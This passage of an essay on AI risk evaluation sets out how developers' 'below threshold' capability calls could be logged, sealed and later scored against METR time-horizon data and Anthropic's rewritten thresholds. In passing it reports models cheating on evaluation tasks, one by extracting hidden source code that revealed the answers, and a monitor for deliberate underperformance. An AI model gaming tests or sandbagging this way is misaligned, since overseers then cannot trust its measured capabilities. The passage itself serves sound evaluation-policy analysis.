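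OpenAI's finding on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is harder to convert to a probability because "does not reach High" expresses no doubt. The company's other remarks help a little. It expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future", and the model passed most of the attack simulations for which OpenAI reported a result. However, it failed the most sophisticated simulation and was not consistent enough at exploiting web applications. A reader might put the chance that the model reaches High at 15 per cent, in the upper part of ODNI's "very unlikely" band, but 5 or 25 per cent would fit the text equally well.

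| Field | METR on Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Threshold | Time horizon above 20 hours | High in cybersecurity, as worded that day |
| Probability that the model meets it | 10% (added) | 15% (added) |
| Elicitation | METR's agent software, on a suite of 170 tasks | Up to 10 context windows; 16 attempts at each hacking challenge and simulation |
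| Window | 6 months (added) | 12 months (added) |
| What refutes the call | METR's next estimate, on a suite with more long tasks, exceeds 20 hours (added) | Outsiders get the same version to take over a monitored, defended network unaided, using methods public on the date of the call (added) |
| Signatories | METR | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; no individual views |
| Safeguards | Not METR's decision | Model not classified as High; existing cyber safeguards continue |

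The entries marked "added" are guesses at what METR and OpenAI might have written. OpenAI's criterion has to go beyond the tests in its system card, because the company considers excellent results on all of them necessary but not sufficient for High. OpenAI's simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target.

METR's entry would have been settled quickly. In January 2026, METR retested Opus 4.5 on 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14 before. The new estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, so the call stood. This was not a severe test, because the two sets of tasks overlapped heavily and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks,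 so they could have provided only weak evidence against a 20-hour call.

Under the squared-error formula, the 10 per cent forecast scores 0.01. METR's "surprised" would score 0.0009 if a reader took it to mean 3 per cent and 0.25 if they took it to mean 50 per cent, a more than 250-fold difference. Neither converted entry should count towards anyone's record, since METR and OpenAI never agreed to the numbers and METR's outcome was already known.

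### False precision

Many professionals dislike using numbers for this kind of judgement. Forecast writers told Lehner and colleagues that a percentage suggests artificial precision and misleads readers. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls ODNI's seven-point scale restrictive and cumbersome, and recalls debates over "likely" and "very likely" that made no difference to the customer. The numbers may also be unreliable, as *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* cites studies in which people's intuitive probabilities were badly calibrated and overconfident.

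The evidence of overconfidence is a good reason to distrust a developer's first numbers, but researchers could discover it only because people had stated numbers. An overconfident analyst who writes "unlikely" instead of a number is still overconfident, but nobody can measure by how much. The usual alternative is for experts to review one another's reasoning. Drawing on other fields, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) argue in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that such reviews alone often teach the wrong lessons.

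A rough measurement can still support a useful probability. A METR researcher wrote that they had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Both figures are far below the 20-hour threshold, so the researcher could reasonably have put a low probability on the model reaching it.

The objection is stronger against unnecessary digits. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* proposes measuring how precise a set of settled forecasts really is, and treats any further digits as noise. A registry could begin with a short list of permitted answers, such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 per cent, and their counterparts above 50. The steps need to be finer at the low end because the difference between 1 and 5 per cent matters a great deal when the harm is catastrophic. Even these steps may be too fine to check. If a developer makes 20 independent calls, the chance that none is wrong is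 82 per cent if the true error rate is 1 per cent, and 36 per cent if it is 5.

Resistance to numbers can also fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put scores out of ten beside its verbal forecasts from 2004 to 2011. Staff first worried that readers would mistake the scores for scientific calculations. They got used to the practice, and the head of the trial reported that it drew more attention to the judgements analysts were making. Developers who still prefer words can keep them and add the number in brackets.

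### Precautionary calls

OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards. That decision is compatible with almost any belief about the model. Suppose a developer counts adding safeguards as a loss of 1 unit and releasing a dangerous model without them as a loss of 20. It should add safeguards whenever it puts the probability of danger above 5 per cent, so a decision to add them shows only that its estimate was above that threshold.

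A "cannot rule it out" call therefore needs two fields, one for the probability that the model meets the threshold and one for the decision about safeguards. A developer might record a 30 per cent chance and still decide to apply the stronger safeguards. If the model turns out to fall short, the forecast scores 0.09 and nobody marks the safeguards as a mistake. If one verdict had to cover both, the developer would be tempted to raise its estimate to justify the safeguards, or lower it to avoid them.

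The estimate can be rough. A developer that already has the safeguards in place should not have to run expensive tests just to get a better score in the registry. If the estimate took only an afternoon, the entry can include that in its sentence on the quality of the evidence.

### Entering every call

A developer could make its record look better by entering only the calls it felt sure of. If 4 of its 20 calls were wrong, its error rate would be 20 per cent, but if it left out 3 of the wrong ones, the rate would appear to be 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent. Omissions can also have innocent causes. METR asks readers not to treat its time horizon measurements as a complete record, because it has limited staff and sometimes skips a release.

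The simplest rule is to make one entry, before release, for each model and each threshold in the developer's policy. OpenAI would make three entries for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one for biology and chemistry, one for cybersecurity, and one for AI self-improvement. Irregular, METR and Apollo would enter their conclusions separately, since they had different evidence. Consecutive numbering would make gaps visible, and anyone could compare the entries with the list of released models.

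Recording every determination creates a smaller problem. A company that releases many weak models can collect dozens of easy successes with forecasts of 1 per cent, and these would hide a few bad mistakes in its average. The registry should keep these entries but report the difficult calls separately, such as those on any model more capable than the developer's previous best.

### Public and sealed entries

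Most of an entry is safe to publish: the model, threshold, date, probability, window and safeguards decision. The elicitation field is riskier to publish, because a full account of how testers got a model to design a pathogen or break into a network could help an attacker do the same. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. Some staff will give more candid estimates if only the scorekeeper sees their names.

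A developer can publish a cryptographic hash of such material to commit itself to the content without revealing it. A hash function is a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to recover a well-protected text from its string or to write a second text with the same string. The developer publishes the string on the day of the call and the text later. Anyone can then run the formula on the text and check that the strings match.

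Short texts need extra protection. If everything except the probability were public, an outsider could try all 101 whole percentages and see which one produced the matching string. Adding a long random number to the text, and keeping that number secret until the text is published, prevents this.

A hash proves only that the text has not changed. A developer could seal two versions, one with a forecast of 5 per cent and the other 60 per cent, then open whichever looked better. It could also never open an embarrassing entry. The registry would therefore accept one sealed text for each numbered entry, set an opening date, and give the worst possible score to any forecast still sealed after that date. An independent custodian, such as a government AI institute, should hold a copy from the start in case the developer loses the text or goes out of business.

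Some details will be too dangerous to publish even years later. For these, the custodian can let a few cleared reviewers read the text, check it against the hash and confirm the score. The probability and the resolution criteria should stay public wherever possible, because outsiders cannot try to refute a call if they do not know what would count as evidence against it.

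## How can a "below threshold" call later be shown right or wrong?

Even when the criteria are public, one sound demonstration that the model has the ability refutes a below-threshold call, but no number of failed attempts proves the call correct, because the next tester may use a better method. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat this as a general limit on testing, because an evaluator can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps, and the model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them with several.

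Repeated failures are still some evidence that a model's success rate is low. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, had its model L4 try 20 times to take over a replica network, and it failed every time. A model that succeeded a quarter of the time with Larkfield's tools would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing all 20 attempts, while one that succeeded a tenth of the time would have about a 12 per cent chance. But these figures apply only to Larkfield's tools, and L4 succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts once the university group gave it different ones.

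A re-test that doesn't find a dangerous ability is more reassuring if it was likely to find the ability in a model that has it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model meets the threshold. If the re-test would expose the ability four times out of five, not finding it cuts that chance to about 2 per cent. If the re-test would expose it only one time in five, the chance falls to about 8 per cent.

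### What counts as a demonstration

A success can also mislead, because the model may have cheated. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It considered none of these a robust measurement. The problem goes beyond this model. An earlier METR review of successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours found that at least 16 per cent were illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

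Resolution criteria should state how scorers will treat cheating, and someone should read the successful attempts before scorers mark a call as refuted. This is awkward in cybersecurity, because finding a way around the rules may be the skill that the threshold describes.

Luck can also produce a false refutation. Larkfield's criterion was 5 successes in 20 attempts. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would meet it about 4 per cent of the time. If ten groups tried separately, there is about a 36 per cent chance that at least one would meet it. The registry could ask any successful group to repeat the result in a fresh set of attempts.

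The criteria also have to specify how reliably the model must succeed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. An attacker who can keep retrying may need only one success, while a laboratory that wants to replace a researcher needs consistency.

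### Where later evidence comes from

Re-testing the same version of the model with better elicitation gives the clearest evidence, since the model has not changed. But competent engineers could disagree about whether something like the Naptime scaffold was an ordinary use of existing tools or a new invention, which would make the call outdated without showing that it was wrong when made. The criteria should therefore name someone to decide.

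Re-testing a model with newer methods can produce lower scores. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower than they had on the old system. The choice of scaffold also matters. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its own scaffold, and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold on a slightly different set of tasks. A re-tester who used only Codex would have rated the model as weaker. A re-test that doesn't find a dangerous capability should therefore count in favour of a "below threshold" call only if the re-tester elicited at least as much capability from the model as the original evaluator did.

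Outside replication reduces bias from the developer's interest in the answer and catches mistakes in running or marking the tests. It adds less if the outsiders copy the developer's methods, because they then share its blind spots. Outsiders also need to be free to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. But under a contract like that, a registry can't treat an outside evaluator's silence as a sign that the evaluator confirmed the call. Evaluators need at least the right to send the registry a verdict.

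After release, users try things that evaluators didn't plan for. By March 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that Cotra thought would take a person weeks or months. This went beyond what the agents' measured time horizons suggested, though the projects were unusually well specified. Agents can also look worse in ordinary use than in tests. METR describes agents that solved difficult hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

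A documented case of a model carrying out the dangerous task unaided would be strong evidence against a "below threshold" call. A lack of such cases only weakly supports the call, because attackers hide their successes and safeguards may have stopped the attempts. After a real incident, investigators may also struggle to establish how much of the work the human did.

A successor's performance is the weakest evidence about whether an earlier call was right. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about 4.9 hours. Metavert gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time as 129 days, so a new model on the trend would have reached about 7.4 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. METR may have underestimated the older model, or Anthropic may have made an unusually large advance. The gap could also be noise, since the estimate on METR's private tasks alone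 was 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly on trend. A surprising result from a successor is a good reason to re-test the older model, but it can't show whether the earlier call was right.

### Calls that nobody re-tests

Most below-threshold calls will probably never face a serious re-test. Statisticians call an observation censored when they stop following a case before learning its outcome. If a patient moves abroad halfway through a cancer trial, the researchers record that the patient was alive on that date, not that the patient was cured. An unrefuted call that nobody has re-tested is censored in the same way. Closing the entry when the resolution window ends adds no information about the model.

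Counting calls that nobody re-tested as correct would reward developers for avoiding scrutiny. Suppose a registry holds 100 below-threshold calls, and outsiders choose 20 to re-test and refute 3. The error rate is 3 per cent if the registry counts the other 80 as correct, but 15 per cent among the calls that were re-tested. Under the first method, a developer could improve its record by withdrawing models early or refusing outsiders access to versions without safeguards.

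The 15 per cent is unreliable too, because outsiders choose which models to test for their own reasons. METR gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. A group hoping for a striking result would re-test the calls that look weakest, which would make the error rate too high. The registry should therefore mark each closed entry as "refuted", "survived a re-test" or "not re-tested". How to score the entries that were not re-tested depends on the scoring rule.

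### Re-testing a random sample

The registry could fix the selection problem by choosing which calls to re-test at random. If it picks 20 of the 100 calls this way and testers refute 3, then 15 per cent is a fair estimate of the share of all 100 that such re-tests would refute, including the 80 that nobody examined. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 38 per cent. The registry could learn more from the same amount of testing by sampling difficult calls more heavily and correcting for this in the average. It should draw the sample after developers have made their calls, so that they don't know which models will be re-tested.

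Every re-test should also involve the same fixed effort. Otherwise the error rate would partly measure how hard people tried, and testers with unlimited money might eventually refute almost any "below threshold" call. METR's usual procedure gives an idea of the effort involved, and typically takes at least one to two weeks. Its staff adjust the scaffold on a small practice set, then run six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 attempts in total. Several people review any attempts that look like cheating.

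The re-test's computing budget also needs a limit. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. If a re-test's budget reaches the point where extra tokens barely help, a slightly larger budget probably wouldn't have changed the result.

If the effort spent on re-testing is fixed, the error rate is the share of calls that a competent team can overturn in, say, two weeks, which will usually be lower than the share that are actually wrong. To estimate the difference, the registry could slip in models it knows have the ability and count how often the team finds it. METR tested its monitor for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in a similar way, and the monitor caught 79 per cent of artificial examples. If re-testers found four-fifths of the planted abilities, an observed error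 rate of 15 per cent would suggest a true rate of about 19 per cent.

Re-testing a small sample of old models is easier to justify than re-testing all of them. The sample's results help people decide how far to trust every new evaluation, while re-testing everything would take time that evaluators could reasonably say they need for new models. Twenty re-tests of two weeks each would occupy a team for 40 weeks, and METR already skips some releases.

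### Retired models and who pays

Re-testers need access to the model. METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on its new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models, but a registry can't count on re-tests happening in time. It could require developers to keep a model available to re-testers until the window closes, or to leave a copy with the custodian. This problem doesn't arise for models whose files anyone can download.

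If a model drawn for re-testing is unavailable, the registry should not quietly replace it, since developers may be quickest to withdraw the models that worry them. It can instead publish a range for the error rate. Suppose 5 models in a sample of 20 are unavailable and testers refute 2 of the other 15 calls. The sample's error rate is then between 10 per cent (2 of 20), if all 5 untested calls were right, and 35 per cent (7 of 20), if all 5 were wrong.

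A developer has little reason to pay for evidence against itself, and a tester who depends on that developer for the next contract has a reason to be less thorough. A shared fund would reduce both problems. Each developer would pay a fee into the fund with every entry, and the registry would choose the tester. The developer would also provide free access to the model, including a version without safeguards. For tests that involve sensitive weapons information, a government institute may have to do the work at public expense.

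### METR's worst case for April 2026

Even a precise claim can be hard to settle, as a forecast from November 2025 shows. While evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous within the next six months. It calculated a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

METR used a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from existing data. Each round draws families of related tasks at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. From each round METR calculated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown in past years, and the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself. It then extended the growth into the future. Since OpenAI might have had similarly capable models in-house before the release, METR moved the starting point back by 60 days. If a round gives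 a time horizon h and a doubling time of d days, the projection for t days after release is

H(t) = h × 2^((t + 60)/d)

For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5 per cent of the rounds exceeded.

A rough calculation shows how cautious METR's bound was. The starting estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. For mid-April, about 150 days after the model's release, the formula gives about 5 hours 20 minutes if time horizons double every seven months, and about 9 hours if they double every four. METR's bound is higher because it also allows for the possibility that the starting estimate was too low.

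METR assumed that OpenAI would make no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. It also relied on confidential information from the company and warned that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

The assumption about breakthroughs could make the forecast impossible to refute. If OpenAI's models had reached 30 hours by April, METR could have replied that a breakthrough must have happened and the forecast no longer applied. METR recognised a similar problem in how it had defined "incremental" development, which depended partly on how much the models improved. To avoid this circularity, it said it would in future use inputs such as calendar time and computing power. A registry entry would have to specify those inputs in advance, such as the largest increase in training computation the forecast covers, and name who would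 confirm them.

### Did the bound hold?

Metavert took these later estimates from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

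On the plainest reading, METR's forecast about OpenAI held, because the public OpenAI models it measured stayed well below the forecast's bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. The news site AIGazine reported about 6.5 hours for one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Smith of the news site gentic.news, counting cheating as success would have raised GPT-5.4 to 13 hours, still just under the bound.

OpenAI's other models leave some doubt. When METR last updated its list of measurements, in May 2026, it had none for GPT-5.5. METR also included the 60-day shift so that the bound would cover models OpenAI had not released. Metavert reports that in May METR judged that AI companies' best internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more by February and March. That is above the bound, but the judgement was about several companies together. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. If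 OpenAI had a similar model 60 days earlier, it existed on 27 April. Of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the one of 11.3 hours would fall below the bound and the other two far above it.

If METR's forecast had covered every company's models, the verdict would have changed within two weeks. METR added Opus 4.6 to its list on 20 February at about 14.5 hours, above the bound. On 3 March it corrected its statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, below the bound. Mythos Preview later exceeded the bound at 17.4 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a person that long.

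METR had also changed its test, using Time Horizon 1.0 to calculate the bound and version 1.1 for the later estimates. According to METR, the new version raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55 per cent and that of Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent. Dividing Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours by 1.11 gives about 15.7 hours on the old scale, which exceeds the bound, but dividing by 1.55 gives about 11.2 hours, which does not. METR has not published 1.0 estimates for models released after November 2025, so outsiders cannot compare the results directly.

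Because the intervals are wide, the verdict also depends on whether the entry uses the whole interval or the central estimate. If a refutation requires the whole interval to be above the bound, none of the four models counts as a refutation, because even Mythos Preview's interval starts below it, at 8.5 hours. If a confirmation requires the whole interval to be below the bound, GPT-5.4 qualifies, but GPT-5.2 doesn't, because its interval extends about ten minutes above the bound. A sensible entry would use the central estimate from a named version of the test and record the interval to indicate how reliable the verdict is.

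The verdict could also depend on the statistical method. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its usual curve could lower recent models' time horizons by up to 35 per cent. In one check, it counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes, although the model had sometimes failed. This made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the estimated time horizon from 12 hours to 9.

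Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so models could cross that range quickly. If METR's growth rate partly reflected those easy gains, its projection for longer tasks was probably too fast, and the bound was even more cautious than METR intended.

Some errors would affect the forecast and the outcome equally. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would move METR's bound and its later measurements together, so the verdict might stay the same. It would matter much more for METR's belief that a 20-hour time horizon is still too short to be dangerous, because that belief depends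 on what 20 hours means in real work.

A scorer should also wait for the window to close before announcing a result. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon of any model by the end of the year would be 24 hours at the median and 40 hours at the 80th percentile. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, METR's updated measurements put the time horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a human working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). That is close to Cotra's 80th percentile from January and well below the March guess, although METR had again changed its tasks.

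### From the bound to the risk call

METR concluded that OpenAI's models over the next six months were unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or to obtain and defend the resources they would need to operate independently of humans. A model at 15 hours would have exceeded the 13 hours 25 minutes in the forecast without undermining that conclusion, because METR considered even 20 hours too low for either danger.

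Another argument for the conclusion did not depend on the exact time horizon. METR expected models to remain unreliable on day-long tasks, so people would have to check their work. If checking a job takes more than a tenth of the time a person would have needed to do it, the speed-up cannot reach tenfold. In June 2026, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, even though it had no reliable time horizon for the model. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI.

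Direct evidence about research speed is scarce, and tests of the models are a poor substitute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. The closest evidence is from inside another company, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

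A doubling in the pace of progress is not directly comparable with a tenfold speed-up of researchers. Researchers who write code ten times faster still have to wait for experiments to run, so progress may speed up much less. The finding also concerns a different developer, months after METR's forecast period ended. Although METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A registry could record METR's verdict, but outsiders could not check it.

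## What happens when the threshold is a matter of judgement or is rewritten?

METR's forecast for April 2026 concerned a number, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has no agreed test, so people have to judge whether a model has reached it. Anthropic also rewrote the threshold twice between its February and August 2026 determinations. A procedure for settling determinations has to handle both problems.

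### A call that rested on a survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first in a series that assesses all the company's models together every three to six months. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from being able to fully automate research in key fields such as AI, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was "very low".

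Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. The determination rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

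Five people at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, so the survey produced 15 answers below 50 per cent and one missing answer.

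The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 49 per cent. If the model fell short, those two estimates would score 0.0001 and 0.24 under the squared-error formula. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 per cent" or letting staff enter any percentage.

METR also thought the survey might have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that it would use the survey to rule the higher risk level in or out, and one table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to people whose answers implied more risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR was also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, because of its own trials of AI and programmers'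 productivity.

Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research. METR also found a gap in this argument, because AI could speed up research enormously without doing all of it. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction.

### Scoring the call and its support separately

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of later evidence, namely its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

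If the record kept only the outcome, the February call would count as a success and the survey would get some of the credit. But a method that always gives the result "below threshold" will be right for as long as models are weak. Its first error will come with the first dangerous model, after people have learned to trust it from a long run of good scores. Scoring only the outcome could also penalize good reasoning, because even a well-calibrated developer will sometimes be wrong.

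A registry could copy the format of METR's review. For each of Anthropic's main claims, METR rated the rigour of the analysis and the adequacy of the information, and said whether it agreed. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but found significant issues with the rigour of the analysis. It was uncertain whether this inability was enough to consider the risk low, but it agreed with the final conclusion.

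A registry entry could therefore have a second grade, for how well the developer's evidence on the day supported the probability it gave. An outside reviewer should give this grade soon after the determination, because it is hard to judge an argument fairly once the outcome is known. The grade should also apply to the original document. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second review drops the complaint about the missing answer, but METR recommends that readers use the first.

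### Three wordings in five months

In 2024 Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration by effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a model would meet the definition if this measure grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the comparison with those years but replaced the measure with the phrase "AI progress". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that wording in April, and Version 3.4 changed it again in July.

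| In force from | What crosses the threshold | Anthropic's reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite of the policy |
| 2 April | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI is plausibly a major reason why progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant AI help | Readers could interpret the February wording in more than one way |
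| 8 July | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed significantly | Progress that is steady or slowing should not count, even if it would be much slower without AI |

Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. According to a footnote in the new text, doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, through three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, doubling the rate means improving 81-fold in a year.

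The two readings are far apart under a simple model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall progress as the product of computing power and better software. If the two normally contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. To allow for the computing power that experiments need, Cotra assumes that the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of researchers' labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.4 and overall progress by about 1.2. A company could therefore cross the February threshold when its researchers worked twice as fast, or only when they worked about nine times as fast, depending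 on how a scorer read one sentence.

The July revision dealt with a different problem by comparing progress with the fastest pace before AI helped, rather than with the pace expected without AI. Suppose that earlier record was 10 points a year on a capability index. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so the pace would now be 6 points without AI, but with AI it is 13. That is more than twice the pace expected without AI, which would cross the April threshold, but only 1.3 times the earlier record, which would not cross the July one. Anthropic argued that in such a case AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, with no reason to expect progress to keep accelerating. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

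This is a good reason, but the revision also made the threshold harder to cross. The July text adds a second comparison and requires that further acceleration "seems likely", where the April text required only that it "could" follow. Any model that meets the July wording therefore also meets the April wording, but some models would meet only the April wording.

A revision can make a threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another. In May, Anthropic rewrote CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, to match more closely the threat it had in mind. The rewrite dropped the requirement that the potential damage be far beyond that of COVID-19 and added a requirement that the model stand in for scarce experts. A model could meet either version without meeting the other, so a scorekeeper cannot apply a verdict on the old text to the new one.

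### The August call

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covered the second Risk Report on 14 August. Anthropic reported that Claude now wrote a large majority of the code added to its products and that AI was significantly speeding up its research. The assessment applied to models as of 15 July, one week after the new wording took effect. Anthropic rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in February. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a technology blog, the company was noticeably less sure of this rating because its best tests had reached their ceiling.

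Anthropic told the public that AI had made research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

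Stating a probability would close this kind of gap. A reader of the public statement might have put the chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold at 10 per cent, while the private version suggests closer to 40. If Anthropic had crossed it, those forecasts would score 0.81 and 0.36.

The other way to cross the threshold, replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, seems to have been further off, so the dispute was about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that an unreleased model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of its ability to substitute for them, up from 54.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

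### What METR, Anthropic and Cotra concluded in the autumn

In September, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. The question resembled the threshold, but METR said it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policy. A scorekeeper who matched the two by wording would have mistaken METR's assessment for a resolution.

On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

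According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The phrase implies that the company had not yet met it, but gives no date or probability. Cotra compared METR's findings with the July wording and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra had not taken part in METR's investigation or seen the unredacted report.

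These statements concern different dates. METR's word "plausible" applied to the models of 15 July, while Cotra relied on a measurement of progress up to October. Cotra's conclusion therefore conflicts with Anthropic's filing but not necessarily with its August call. If Anthropic first crossed the threshold in September, the August call was right when the company made it but became outdated within weeks.

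Crossing the threshold also doesn't necessarily mean a high risk of catastrophe. The threshold is meant to warn people while there is still time to act, and the danger also depends on how far the acceleration has gone, how the models behave and what safeguards are in place. Anthropic could have been wrong about the threshold in August and right about the risk. A registry should record the two claims separately. Otherwise critics could cite a missed threshold as proof of danger, and the company could cite a few months without incident as proof that it was right about the threshold.

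The threshold still matters when the risk is low. Anthropic's policy requires it to obtain at least one full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold. If Anthropic concludes that the model is below the threshold, it doesn't have to obtain that review.

### How the August call would resolve

Both the April and July texts begin with the condition that "we determine" the threshold has been met. Taken literally, this means Anthropic can never be wrong, because the threshold is crossed only when the company decides it is. A scorer would have to ignore those words and ask whether the remaining conditions were true on 15 July.

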